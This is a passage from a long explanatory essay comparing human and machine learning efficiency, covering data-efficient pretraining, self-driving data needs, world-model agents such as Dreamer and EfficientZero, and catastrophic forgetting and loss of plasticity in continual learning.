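| Strong weight decay, one network of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited networks of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are projections from smaller experiments. The best single network Kim and colleagues actually trained was worth 2.09 times the data, and their best ensemble, of five networks, 3.75 times.

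This tests the argument from brain size more directly than the Chinchilla formula does, because it uses a human-scale amount of text and training suited to a large network. Unlimited size helped only about as much as having a little over twice the data. That understates the total benefit of size, since the baseline networks were already very large for so little text. But it gives no sign that a brain-sized network would need thousands of times less data.

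Kim and colleagues report a bigger gain on mathematics. They trained eight copies of a pretrained three-billion-parameter Llama model on four billion more tokens of mathematical text. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, against 39.2% for a single model trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Some of the saving came from fixing poor settings, since just updating the weights after smaller batches of text raised the score on four billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

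Later work has further reduced the amount of general text needed for training. Xu and colleagues hid random parts of the input during training. Added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens for hundreds of passes. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, so that a network settled into a somewhat different solution every two passes. They saved each solution, used it to help teach the next, and combined the predictions of up to 128 of them in their main experiment. A scaled-up version with 960 passes did as well as a standard model trained on about 12.9 times as much text.

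Byrnes thinks such tricks are useful to an engineer who is short of data but somewhat off-topic in a comparison with people. People don't have time to go over everything they have ever heard 960 times, and the same objection applies to imagined practice.

### Making new training data

Yang and colleagues used extra computing to generate new training text. Their method finds pairs of related documents in the corpus, such as a research paper and the code that implements it, and trains a model to write one from the other. It then runs the model on the whole corpus and mixes the output into the training data. Given a post about coffee houses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines.

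They tested this with a three-billion-parameter model, 10 billion tokens of real text and 75 billion tokens of generated text. They also trained one model that only repeated the real text and another that had 20 times more real text. The generated text improved question answering 42% as much as the extra real text did. With 50 billion real tokens, the share was 48%, but the model with extra real text then had only about ten times more. The gains were small, at 2.3 and 0.8 percentage points. In the smaller run, 15% of the generated documents had factual errors, compared with 2% of real documents.

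Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tried data that contained no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at the same time, following a rule based on their neighbours. They used grids of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states, and picked a new random rule for every sequence. To predict the next grid, a model has to infer the rule from the earlier ones, and they hoped this ability would carry over to language.

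Training models on 164 million automaton tokens before ordinary pretraining lowered perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, by up to 6%. The models also reached a given loss up to 1.6 times faster. The automaton tokens worked better than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of real text. Knoche cites the result as an example of a better method saving both data and computing.

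In October 2026, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues largely undercut that result in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They reproduced a 5.4% improvement with the original settings. When they gave the numbers that represent each token much smaller random starting values, models improved both with and without the warm-up, but those without it improved more, and the difference disappeared. With equal total computation, the warm-up never beat training only on real text, even if that meant repeating 100 million tokens many times. It still helped as an extra stage before training on 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, roughly the amount a child gets, but the benefit was gone by one billion.

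None of these studies trained models at close to the scale of a leading model. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect their savings to persist with more data. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that repeated or paraphrased text becomes a worse substitute for fresh text as models and corpora grow, though their largest model had only 600 million parameters. If Qin and colleagues are right, the thirteenfold saving at 100 million tokens would shrink at the scale of trillions. Even the full thirteenfold saving would leave most of the difference in word counts unexplained.

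### A speculative case for much larger networks

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern Branwen (2024) suggests that size could matter far more with a different style of training. Gwern proposes training an extremely oversized network on a small, diverse and carefully filtered dataset with a very high learning rate. The network would perform badly for most of its training and memorise little. Near the end, it would jump to a solution that generalises as people do. Gwern thinks this could explain why people learn from so little and remember so little of what they read.

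Gwern rates this speculation "unlikely" to be right. Kim and colleagues tested some of the same ingredients, including networks up to 140 times larger for their data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, and performance improved smoothly. But their networks were still tiny compared with a brain, and the experiments didn't use the unusual learning rates the proposal depends on. Gwern suggests training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps and testing them on arithmetic, small images and inputs designed to fool them. A jump in those scores would mean the formulas above badly underestimate the benefit of larger networks.

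### How much practice cars and people need

Driving is in some ways a better test than text loss, because people and machines do the same job and we can count their crashes. Florida requires teenagers to log 50 supervised hours before getting a licence, according to the publication Transformer. Its reporter did so and has driven for more than 14 years without an accident. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles.

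Self-driving fleets have driven far more. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the fleet adds around 50 million miles a quarter, which would bring the total to about 320 million by the end of September. Waymo's system has also driven billions of miles in simulation.

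Tesla's total is larger but less comparable, because Tesla drivers have to supervise the system. They had driven over 8 billion miles with it by February 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet's Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone*, and 10 billion by June, according to Knoche. At that pace, the total would be at least 13 billion by December.

These totals greatly exaggerate how much experience the systems needed to learn to drive, because many of the miles came after the cars could already drive well. Clubic describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research institute of American car insurers, of 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars between 2021 and 2024. The cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They can't have needed the hundreds of millions of miles they have driven since then to reach that level.

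The amount of driving in a training set is more informative. Waymo's researchers trained the models in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) on about 500,000 hours of driving, not counting any simulation, which is 10,000 times the 50 hours Florida requires of a teenage learner.

The two learners also reach different levels of skill. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. The comparison is the company's own and covers only city streets in five areas, but a teenager who has just passed the test is unlikely to be as safe as the cars, so some of the extra data has produced extra skill. The cars also have more sensory information than a person's eyes provide, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough. But the teenager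 can drive in a town they have never visited, and starts lessons with about 16 years of other experience.

### Whether the car's computer is too small

Knoche thinks self-driving systems probably need so much data mainly because the network in the car is small. He rules out a missing world model as the reason because Waymo and Tesla already train their systems inside learned simulators. Those simulators can run in data centres, but the network that steers has to fit in the vehicle. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each if it held nothing else. A network of that size would be almost 5,000 times smaller than the brain, counting one parameter per synapse.

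The Chinchilla formula shows how a small network could become a bottleneck. More data shrinks the data term but not the size term. With the constants for text, a network of 32 billion parameters can't get its loss below 1.924 however much data it trains on, so it could never match the 1.878 of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. The constants for driving are different, but Waymo's researchers also found that performance improves as a power of the computing used in training. They found that as the computing budget grows, the best model size grows 1.5 times as fast as the best amount of data.

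A larger network helps only if there is enough data, at least under ordinary training. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes driving models trained on a public Waymo dataset. Beyond a certain size, doubling the parameters improved accuracy by only 2%, and the models began to overfit. Kim and colleagues had the same trouble with text until they increased weight decay.

Waymo's safety record weakens Knoche's further suggestion that truly solving self-driving may require a hardware upgrade. Waymo's network also has to fit in a car, and it already has fewer crashes on city streets than people do. Comparing such a network with the whole brain also overstates the difference in size, since much of the brain deals with things like speech, faces and walking. It is still plausible that a small network can drive well but needs far more data than a larger one to learn how. However, a larger network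 would have to reduce the data needed for driving by much more than anyone has measured for text.

### Byrnes's challenge and Knoche's bet

Byrnes gives driving as an example of a skill that no known general algorithm could master with 30 hours in real cars and minimal instruction, even after the equivalent of an 18-year childhood spent on virtual worlds, YouTube and books. He thinks that if this worked, somebody would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

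In his reply, Knoche agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for training a world model that supports navigation and carries over to new tasks. But he doesn't think having them would make the job far easier. The resulting system might be too big for a car's computer, and he expects the missing ideas to need more computing of some kind.

He also gives about a 60% chance that a greatly scaled-up version of EfficientZero V2, a game-playing agent that plans with a learned world model, could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied real driving. It might need a few familiar additions to prevent overfitting. It would also need at least 16 terabytes of memory, which is more than a thousand times what Tesla's current hardware has and about as much as fourteen of the eight-chip servers that typically run a leading language model.

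Two years of round-the-clock driving is about 17,500 hours, and Waymo's researchers used nearly 30 times as much. Success would be strong evidence that larger networks and planning can replace a lot of driving data. It wouldn't meet Byrnes's challenge, though, because 17,500 hours is almost 600 times his 30 hours. All of that time would also be spent practicing driving, while a teenager's earlier experience is mostly about other things.

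Byrnes accepts that it is coherent to think of the brain as being like a language model with 100 trillion parameters, which needs less data because it is larger. He thinks this view is wrong, partly because brains keep learning throughout life and partly because the cortex's circuits look nothing like a language model's layers. Those differences are real, but we can't tell from them how much data each one saves.

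Byrnes's argument that somebody would have done it already is fairly good evidence about methods that are cheap to try, but weaker evidence about methods that would need 16 terabytes of memory and a long, expensive training run. But the limits of a car's computer only explain what companies can put on the road. A laboratory could run the network in a data centre and have it drive in a simulator, so the lack of any such demonstration still counts somewhat in his favour.

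A simulator could also distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could train the same kind of learner at several sizes, from 32 billion parameters into the trillions, and record how many hours of real driving data each needs to reach a fixed crash rate in an unfamiliar city. If the hours fell steeply as the network grew, the small computers in today's cars would explain much of why those cars need so much data. If the hours levelled off far above 50, making the network larger would not be enough.

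Byrnes's challenge needs a separate experiment, in which the learner first trains on general experience without any driving practice. That experience could include video from the passenger seat, since teenagers have spent years there. The learner would then practice driving for 30 to 50 hours and take its test in bad weather on roads it hadn't seen. If existing methods passed with a network of any size, Byrnes would be wrong about driving. A failure would be harder to interpret because the network might have been too small, so researchers would have to repeat the test with larger networks until extra size stopped helping.

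## Whether learned world models are the missing piece

Knoche and Byrnes both think the brain uses model-based reinforcement learning. According to Knoche, Byrnes expects the missing piece to be an undiscovered version of it, whereas Knoche would extend the existing methods. Those methods learn much more from each hour of real experience, but it is less clear that what they learn in one setting helps in another.

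### Learning with and without a model

Suppose an office robot fetches coffee. One corridor leads to machine A and another to machine B, and the robot earns a reward of 1 if it returns with coffee and 0 if it doesn't. A model-free learner keeps one number for each corridor, V, which estimates the reward for going that way. After every trip it moves the number a tenth of the way toward the actual reward, r:

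V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V)

Machine A has always worked, so its corridor has a value of 1. Machine B works half the time, so its corridor has a value of about 0.5. Then machine A breaks. Each wasted trip multiplies the value of corridor A by 0.9, so it falls to 0.48 after seven trips. A robot that always picks the corridor with the higher value won't try corridor B until then.

A model-based learner stores where each corridor leads and how often each machine works. If this robot sees a technician wheel machine A away, it can work out that corridor A no longer leads to coffee and waste no trips. It could also keep the simple values and update them by simulating the seven wasted trips, which takes some computing but no walking. But simulated trips can teach the wrong values if the model's predictions are wrong. If the robot concludes from one empty cup that machine A is permanently broken, it will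 learn to avoid a working machine.

People and animals seem to switch between habit and planning, depending on how well they have mastered a task and how much their surroundings are changing. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) summarise the evidence in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*.

### One cycle of a Dreamer agent

Dreamer, a series of agents from Google DeepMind, uses imagined practice in worlds more complicated than two corridors. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3.

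The agent starts by playing. A network called the actor picks each action from the current situation without looking ahead. The agent stores the pictures, actions and rewards in a memory that holds up to five million steps.

It then trains its world model on stretches of this memory, each 64 steps long. An encoder compresses every picture into a short code. The world model uses the earlier codes and actions to predict the next code, the next reward and whether the game will continue. A decoder also learns to rebuild each picture from its code, which forces the code to keep useful information. Otherwise the agent could make prediction trivial by giving every picture the same code.

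The agent can now practise without the game. Starting from a remembered moment, the actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next code and reward, and the actor picks again, for 15 steps. Many rewards lie further ahead than that, so another network, the critic, estimates how much reward would follow. While the game continues, the agent scores each imagined step by working backwards from the last one:

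Rₜ = rₜ + γ × [(1 − λ) × vₜ + λ × Rₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward and vₜ is the critic's estimate. λ = 0.95 sets the weight of the imagined future relative to the critic's estimate, and γ = 0.997 makes later rewards count slightly less. If an action scores higher than the critic's estimate, training makes the actor more likely to choose it.

The improved actor then returns to the real game and reaches situations the agent has not seen before. Training the world model on recordings of these situations corrects some of its mistakes, and the cycle repeats.

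DreamerV3 gets most of its practice in simulations run by its learned world model. In Minecraft, it trains on each real step about 32 times and simulates 15 steps from it each time, which makes about 480 simulated steps for every real one. With its settings for an Atari test limited to two hours of play, the ratio is 1,920 to one.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a building and survival game set in a randomly generated landscape. To find a diamond, a player has to chop wood, make a series of better tools, smelt iron and dig deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 actions.

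DreamerV3 was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a specially designed sequence of lessons. Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents, and each found at least one diamond over about 1,400 hours of play. Each agent also trained on 480 imagined steps for every real one, or about 76 years of imagined play. Even so, by the end of training the agents found diamonds in only 0.4% of games, each lasting up to half an hour. They also had help, since they earned a reward for each of 12 items on the way, could craft an item with one command, and did not have to hold down a key to break a block.

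The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. Larger versions scored higher and needed less practice on the actual tasks, which fits the finding that larger language models can learn as much from less data.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 without letting it play the game, using 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players with an ordinary mouse and keyboard. The agent learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally to improve by practising inside its own predictions. It found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 test games of an hour each. Without the practice stage, it found none, and made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of games instead of 29%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general model that Google had trained on text and images, made one in 11.2%.

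That is good evidence that imagined practice adds something imitation doesn't. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the researchers also gave the agent a fixed, ordered list of 25 subtasks, from collecting logs to mining the diamond. The agent had to carry out each subtask but not work out the plan.

In a separate test, Hafner and colleagues examined whether the world model could learn from fewer action labels, the records of which keys and mouse movements the player used. The agent that found diamonds had labels for all of its recordings. For this test, the world model trained on all the video but had labels for only 100 hours. It got 85% of the benefit of full labelling on one measure of picture accuracy and all of it on another. With ten hours of labels, it got 53% and 75% on the same two measures. This could matter a great deal, since the internet is full of video with no record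 of anyone's actions. But nobody used the sparsely labelled model to train an agent that finds diamonds.

They also tested whether the model could predict the effects of actions in new surroundings. Minecraft has two regions that look quite unlike its main world, one full of lava and red rock and the other full of black towers. The world model was trained on video of all three, but the actions were labelled only in the main world. In the other two regions, it still got 76% to 80% of the benefit of full labelling. An earlier version trained without video of the lava region predicted it poorly. So the model could apply what it had learned about actions to places it had seen only in unlabelled video, but it still needed that video.

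A person playing inside its predictions could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. However, its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

### Two hours of Atari

Dreamer uses its world model only for practice. The agent in *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses its model to look ahead while it plays. Before each move in an Atari game, it samples eight candidate actions and predicts 16 steps in total to see where they lead, giving more steps to the candidates that look best. It then plays the best one and trains a network to choose that action directly in future.

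It also searches stored positions again with its improved world model, which gives it better training targets without any new play. With the published settings, it re-searches 256 old positions for every real step, which adds about 4,000 predicted steps.

The usual test for such agents gives them 100,000 moves, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to a human tester.

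| Agent | Predicted steps per real move | Mean score | Median score | Games ahead of the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | 16 to choose the move, about 4,000 to re-search old positions | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 of 26 |
| BBF | no planning or imagined practice | 2.25 | 0.92 | 12 of 26 |
| DreamerV3 | 1,920 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 9 of 25 |

EfficientZero V2's mean score overstates its performance, because two games, Breakout and Demon Attack, account for about two fifths of it. The median score and the number of games in which it beats the human tester are fairer measures, and by both it is still ahead overall.

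BBF's result complicates the case for world models. Its mean score was about twice DreamerV3's, although it neither searches nor practises inside a world model. It does predict its own future internal representations as an extra training task. It also has a larger network than EfficientZero V2 and reuses its data more heavily. At least in short Atari tests, planning reduces the amount of real play an agent needs, but other methods can achieve much of the same reduction.

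EfficientZero V2 also fails badly in some games. It scored 99.8 on Private Eye, where random play scores 24.9 and the human scored 69,571. On Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it scored 0 and the human scored 29.6. On Seaquest, its score was less than 5% of the way from the random-play score to the human score.

In Private Eye and Freeway, rewards come only after a long run of good moves. An agent that plays almost at random at first may never earn one. Its memory then contains no rewards, its world model predicts none, and imagined practice can't show that one action is better than another. More play helps. With 500 times as much, in a somewhat different version of the test, DreamerV3 scored 26,432 on Private Eye and slightly beat the human on Freeway. Getting diamonds in Minecraft is difficult for the same reason, so the 12 intermediate rewards and the list of subtasks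 matter.

A person knows that a detective should look for clues without first being rewarded for it, so Knoche attributes these failures mainly to the agents' lack of prior knowledge. A commenter on his essay cites a supporting example, a system that learned Atari-style games from nearly as little play as people do. Its designers wrote the general form of its world model by hand, including the ideas of objects, physics, agents and goals. Another commenter objected that the system doesn't use deep learning. This limits the evidence, but the result still suggests that a world model's starting assumptions matter as much as having one at all.

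### What language models have instead

Language models start with a great deal of that knowledge. They lack a separate component that predicts the results of actions, trains on what actually happens and gives the language model somewhere to practise. Knoche describes both RLVR and training on human ratings as model-free, because they improve the language model using its actual attempts. A partial exception is the network many developers train to imitate human raters. It can score answers that no person has seen, but it predicts only the rating, not what would happen in the world.

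Researchers disagree about how far pretraining produces a world model anyway. The best-known evidence in favour is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. *Three-in-One World Model* (2026) recounts that it developed an internal representation of the board without being given the rules. But *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on the use of these models in economics, calls the evidence "at best mixed". It cites a model that Vafa and colleagues trained on turn-by-turn directions from 12.6 million New York taxi rides. The model could give valid routes, but the street map they implied was badly wrong.

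Such failures don't necessarily separate machines from people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) finds that people's everyday causal reasoning also departs from what a tidy internal model would produce, in some of the same ways. A more specific limitation may be where language models get their knowledge. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that they learn the compressed picture of the world that people put into their writing. That picture includes a lot about things people discuss, such as contracts and motives, but probably little about how a wet towel folds.

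A language model can also plan by writing out its reasoning (chain of thought). Asked to rearrange a warehouse, it may propose a layout, notice that a forklift couldn't turn in one of the aisles, and try another. This is planning with a world model of sorts, but training corrects the model's predictions less directly than Dreamer's. Dreamer's training compares each prediction with what happened next. RLVR usually rewards only the final result, so a wrong prediction along the way goes uncorrected unless it makes that result wrong.

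The labs have had little reason to build anything more like Dreamer, because their models can usually practise in the real environment. A commenter on Knoche's essay makes this point about RLVR. A coding agent can find out what a command does by running it on a disposable copy of the computer. That often takes less compute than predicting the result with a huge network, and it gives the right answer. Some digital experiments, such as training another large network, are slow, but most tasks that labs now use for RLVR are quick to run.

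This weakens the case for world models in mathematics and programming, but not in work where an attempt is slow, expensive, dangerous or impossible to repeat. Hafner and colleagues give the example of a half-trained robot, which can hurt people or break things while it practises. Office work can have the same problem. In The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to produce specialised datasets, argues that most work is hard to turn into an environment that a program can grade. Even with a recording of someone doing a job well, it is difficult to know how the alternatives would have turned out.

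A good world model would answer that question, but it would need data on how customers, colleagues and laboratories respond to unusual actions, and Ho complains that this data barely exists. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the difficulty is real. A company can't gather the data by trial and error, as Dreamer can when it walks into lava, because some errors, such as insulting its largest customer, would do real damage.

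### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

Yann LeCun's proposal changes what the world model predicts. Dreamer has to rebuild pictures, and a language model has to predict exact tokens, but much of that detail is both unpredictable and useless. Someone driving past a tree needs to know that it will stay where it is and has no use for the position of every leaf. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts only a summary. One network, f, turns the current scene xₜ into a summary, and another, g, predicts the summary of the next scene from it. If the system also receives the action aₜ, training can minimise

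‖ g(f(xₜ), aₜ) − f(xₜ₊₁) ‖²

The network can omit the leaves from its summary. It could also omit everything, because its predictions would be perfect if every scene had the same summary. Designers have to add something to prevent this.

The idea is close to what some existing agents do. EfficientZero V2, for example, also trains its world model to predict an encoding of the next state without reconstructing the image. LeCun's broader hypothesis is that such a model can learn from ordinary video at scale and then guide many kinds of action. Transformer describes a demonstration in which a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. This shows transfer to new objects, but planning with such models still works only on fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants world models that also cover abstract actions, so that a system could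 break a goal like entering a new market into steps and predict the results.

In a March 2026 paper, Dupoux and colleagues treat the world model as only one part of what is missing. They divide learning into System A, which learns by observing, and System B, which learns by acting. System A can learn from huge amounts of data, but it can't choose what to look at next and struggles to tell causes from coincidences. System B can test causes by acting, but it needs many attempts. A world model from System A can reduce that number, and System B can seek out experiences that improve the world model.

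Engineers now decide when a model learns in each way, usually by training it in a fixed series of stages. Dupoux and colleagues would give this job to a controller, System M. It would monitor signals such as prediction errors and uncertainty, and direct the rest of the system to explore, watch someone, plan, or replay a memory. A toddler with a new toy does something like this when she pokes it, watches another child, and tries again. Parts of System M already exist. Some agents replay surprising memories more often, and some language models learn when to answer at once and when to think for longer. Nobody has combined these parts into one system that manages its own learning.

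The authors propose to build it by imitating evolution. Let φ stand for the agent's "genes", which set its starting state, and let L measure how badly it does over its lifetime. The search looks for the φ that makes L smallest, where

A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

Systems A and B change with experience, while M stays fixed for life. But an entire life provides only one data point about φ, so Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points, for a total of trillions.

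They call the design a blueprint, report no experiments with it, and think that fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are "probably decades away". They give no basis for that estimate, so it deserves little weight. Their diagnosis is more useful. It implies that engineers would still have to decide what a language model should learn and when, even if it had a good world model.

### Whether language models can invent explanations

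Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a stronger claim for world models in a 2026 position paper, "LLMs can't jump". According to The Decoder's summary, he argues that language models are good at deduction (drawing conclusions from known premises) and induction (generalising from examples), but fail at creative abduction, which means inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words. A doctor who explains a fever by a known infection is choosing from familiar causes, whereas the first person to propose that invisible living things cause disease had to invent one. As a remedy, Zahavy suggests a world model that responds to actions, so that a system could run experiments on situations that never occurred.

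The argument depends on the claims that language models lack this ability and that a world model would supply it. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) describes replies that question both claims. Farmer disputes that abduction needs grounding in a real or simulated body, and Gangloff argues that the "jump" consists of several abilities, which tests should measure separately.

The first claim is hard to maintain in its broad form now that language models prove long-open theorems, some of which take new ideas. Zahavy could reply that a proof starts from agreed axioms, while the jump leads from evidence to new ones, but that would narrow the claim to scientific theories. As for the remedy, a simulator that has learned only familiar physics may reproduce only that physics. Experiments inside it can reveal consequences of its assumptions that nobody had noticed, but showing that those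 assumptions are false takes evidence from the real world.

### What carries over to new tasks

Robotics researchers are already trying to make world models more adaptable. Dupoux and colleagues cite a 2026 method that combines several world models while the robot is running. They find such work exciting but consider it a minor variation on a rigid system compared with a child learning a whole language. Waymo's new driving simulator, which Knoche mentions, is a better example of reuse because it builds on Genie 3, DeepMind's general video model. The baby-video predictor that Aw and colleagues published this year is another example.

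| System | What carried over | What remains unshown |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | One set of training settings, to over 150 tasks | Knowledge from one task helping with another |
| EfficientZero V2 | One algorithm, to games and simulated robots | Knowledge from one task helping with another |
| Dreamer 4 | The effects of actions, to parts of Minecraft it had only watched | Playing a different game |
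| V-JEPA 2 | Moving things, to unfamiliar objects | Long or varied tasks |
| Waymo's simulator | General video prediction, to the sensors of a car | Anything outside driving |
| Aw and colleagues' predictor | What it learned from baby videos, to judging depth and simple physics | Choosing actions |

These kinds of transfer are useful, but none comes close to what a teenager brings to a first driving lesson. DreamerV3 and EfficientZero V2 show that one recipe can learn many tasks. They train a new network for each one, so a thousand hours of Minecraft wouldn't help in their first hour of Atari. Hafner and colleagues list a single world model across many domains as future work.

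Planning over several time scales is another gap. DreamerV3 imagines 15 steps at a time, which in Minecraft is three quarters of a second. The critic extends this, but only so far. Because each step multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.997, a reward 17 seconds away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 20 minutes away for

0.997^24,000 ≈ 5 × 10⁻³²

of it. A diamond at the end of a typical game therefore has no practical influence on the first move. The agent gets there because nearer rewards lead it from one item to the next.

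People plan such a task in large steps, like finding iron, and work out the hand movements only when they need them. A commenter on Knoche's essay thinks this ability, called temporal abstraction, is crucial to human efficiency and that few designs connect it properly to a world model. He thinks EfficientZero comes closest but still isn't very close.

Language models may already have much of this ability, because words describe actions on any scale, from "press the button" to "change careers". Voyager, a Minecraft agent that relies on a language model, gets about as far through the game's sequence of tools as DreamerV3. But it acts through commands that engineers had already written for the game, so it doesn't have to learn how to move. An obvious next step is to have a world model learn the movements and a language model set the subtasks, replacing the list that researchers wrote for Dreamer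 4.

A transferable learner also has to correct itself after only a few surprises. The coffee robot could change its plan after one look at the technician because its model stored what it knew about machine A separately. A neural world model spreads its knowledge over millions of weights and adjusts them a little at a time. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 trains on each real step about 32 times, mixed with older experience. Its tests don't measure how quickly it would recover if the rules changed mid-game.

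Language models are better at this. GPT-6 Astra learned ARC Prize's games quickly without a separate world model or any change to its weights. This counts heavily against the idea that only a Dreamer-like algorithm can learn quickly from interaction, although those games had none of the clutter of a real street. It also suggests that a language model could revise its beliefs in context while a world model supplies practice where real attempts are expensive. Knoche thinks that to keep learning on the job, such a system would also need a way to move what it has learned from its context into its weights.

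## Whether models must keep changing their weights after release

A developer could move what a model has learned from its context into its weights by running a little more training on each day's work. But the extra training can damage what the model already knows, and a network that trains for long enough may also get worse at learning new things. Researchers have partial remedies for both problems, tested mostly on models far smaller than the leading ones. They disagree about whether either problem is the main thing that stops a language model from learning on the job.

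### How new learning overwrites old learning

Suppose a café has a tiny network that predicts the price of a drink by adding up the weights of its ingredients, with one weight for coffee and one for milk. The network first learns that a latte, which contains both, costs £4. Both weights start at zero and gradient descent raises them equally, so each ends up at 2. The café then trains it on espressos, which contain only coffee and cost £3. The coffee weight rises to 3 and the milk weight stays at 2. The network now predicts the right price for an espresso but predicts £5 for a latte.

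That is catastrophic forgetting on a very small scale. The network could have fit both prices with a coffee weight of 3 and a milk weight of 1, but nothing in the espresso data pushed the milk weight down. Neither training on black tea, which shares no ingredients with a latte, nor more training on lattes would have changed the network's price for a latte. *Maslow’s Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, by Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, is consistent with this: it reports that networks forget most when the two tasks are moderately similar.

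*Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), sorts the traditional remedies into three families. Rehearsal mixes old material into new training. The café could include some lattes with the espressos, and gradient descent would find weights that suit both. But somebody has to store the old data, which may be private. Regularisation discourages changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. If the café protected the coffee weight this way, the network would keep the right price for a latte but couldn't learn the price of an espresso. Isolation gives each task its own weights. The network could then price both drinks, but what it learned about coffee from espressos would no longer help it with lattes.

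Researchers usually test these methods on only a handful of tasks. Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues tested them on much longer sequences of simple image tasks in *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning* (2023) and found that all the major types eventually broke down.

### Losing the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity is a failure in which long training leaves a network unable to learn new tasks well. It is the opposite of forgetting, in which a network loses old tasks but can still learn new ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity in 2023 by training networks on thousands of tasks in sequence, each requiring them to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy was 89% on an early task but 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers can reach.

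Dead units are one cause. A common kind of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training pushes its weights so far that the total is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero. Gradient descent can't revive it, because a small change to its weights doesn't change the output. A network that accumulates dead units has fewer units left to learn with.

The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, runs ordinary backpropagation and also scores how much each unit contributes to the layers after it. Every so often it replaces a tiny fraction of the lowest-scoring units with new ones. A new unit has random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb the network's output until it has learned something useful. With this change, the networks seemed to keep their plasticity indefinitely.

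Andrew Lampinen notes in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026) that ordinary techniques such as weight decay and layer normalisation (which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range) can also substantially reduce loss of plasticity. Most language models already use both. He adds that some researchers blame loss of plasticity on the abrupt switches between tasks in these experiments, whereas the real world usually changes more gradually.

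Continual backpropagation is therefore good evidence that loss of plasticity can be fixed, at least in small networks. It is weaker evidence for Sutton's claim, which Sequoia Capital quotes, that the ideas behind it make forgetting "totally curable". In the café example, the espresso training overwrites a coffee weight that is in constant use, so replacing idle units wouldn't protect it. Replacing units could even cause forgetting, if a unit that looks idle stores a skill nobody has needed for a while.

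### Fast and slow learning in the brain

People forget too, but rarely like this. The usual explanation is that two parts of the brain learn at different speeds. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes how the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly in patterns of neurons that overlap relatively little. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes more slowly, much as an artificial network does. In the standard theory, the hippocampus replays recent experiences, especially during sleep, so that the cortex can learn them gradually while also practising other things, much like mixing lattes in with the espressos.

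*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a released language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, because nothing moves from the model's context into its weights. People with this condition, which damage to the hippocampus can cause, may keep old memories but cannot form new lasting ones.

In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better*, Christopher Kanan points out that people seem to replay fairly recent experiences, not their childhoods. A neural network that relies on replay, by contrast, has to store something about every task it has learned. If Kanan is right, the brain must have another way of protecting old memories, and copying its replay would not be enough to keep a network from forgetting.

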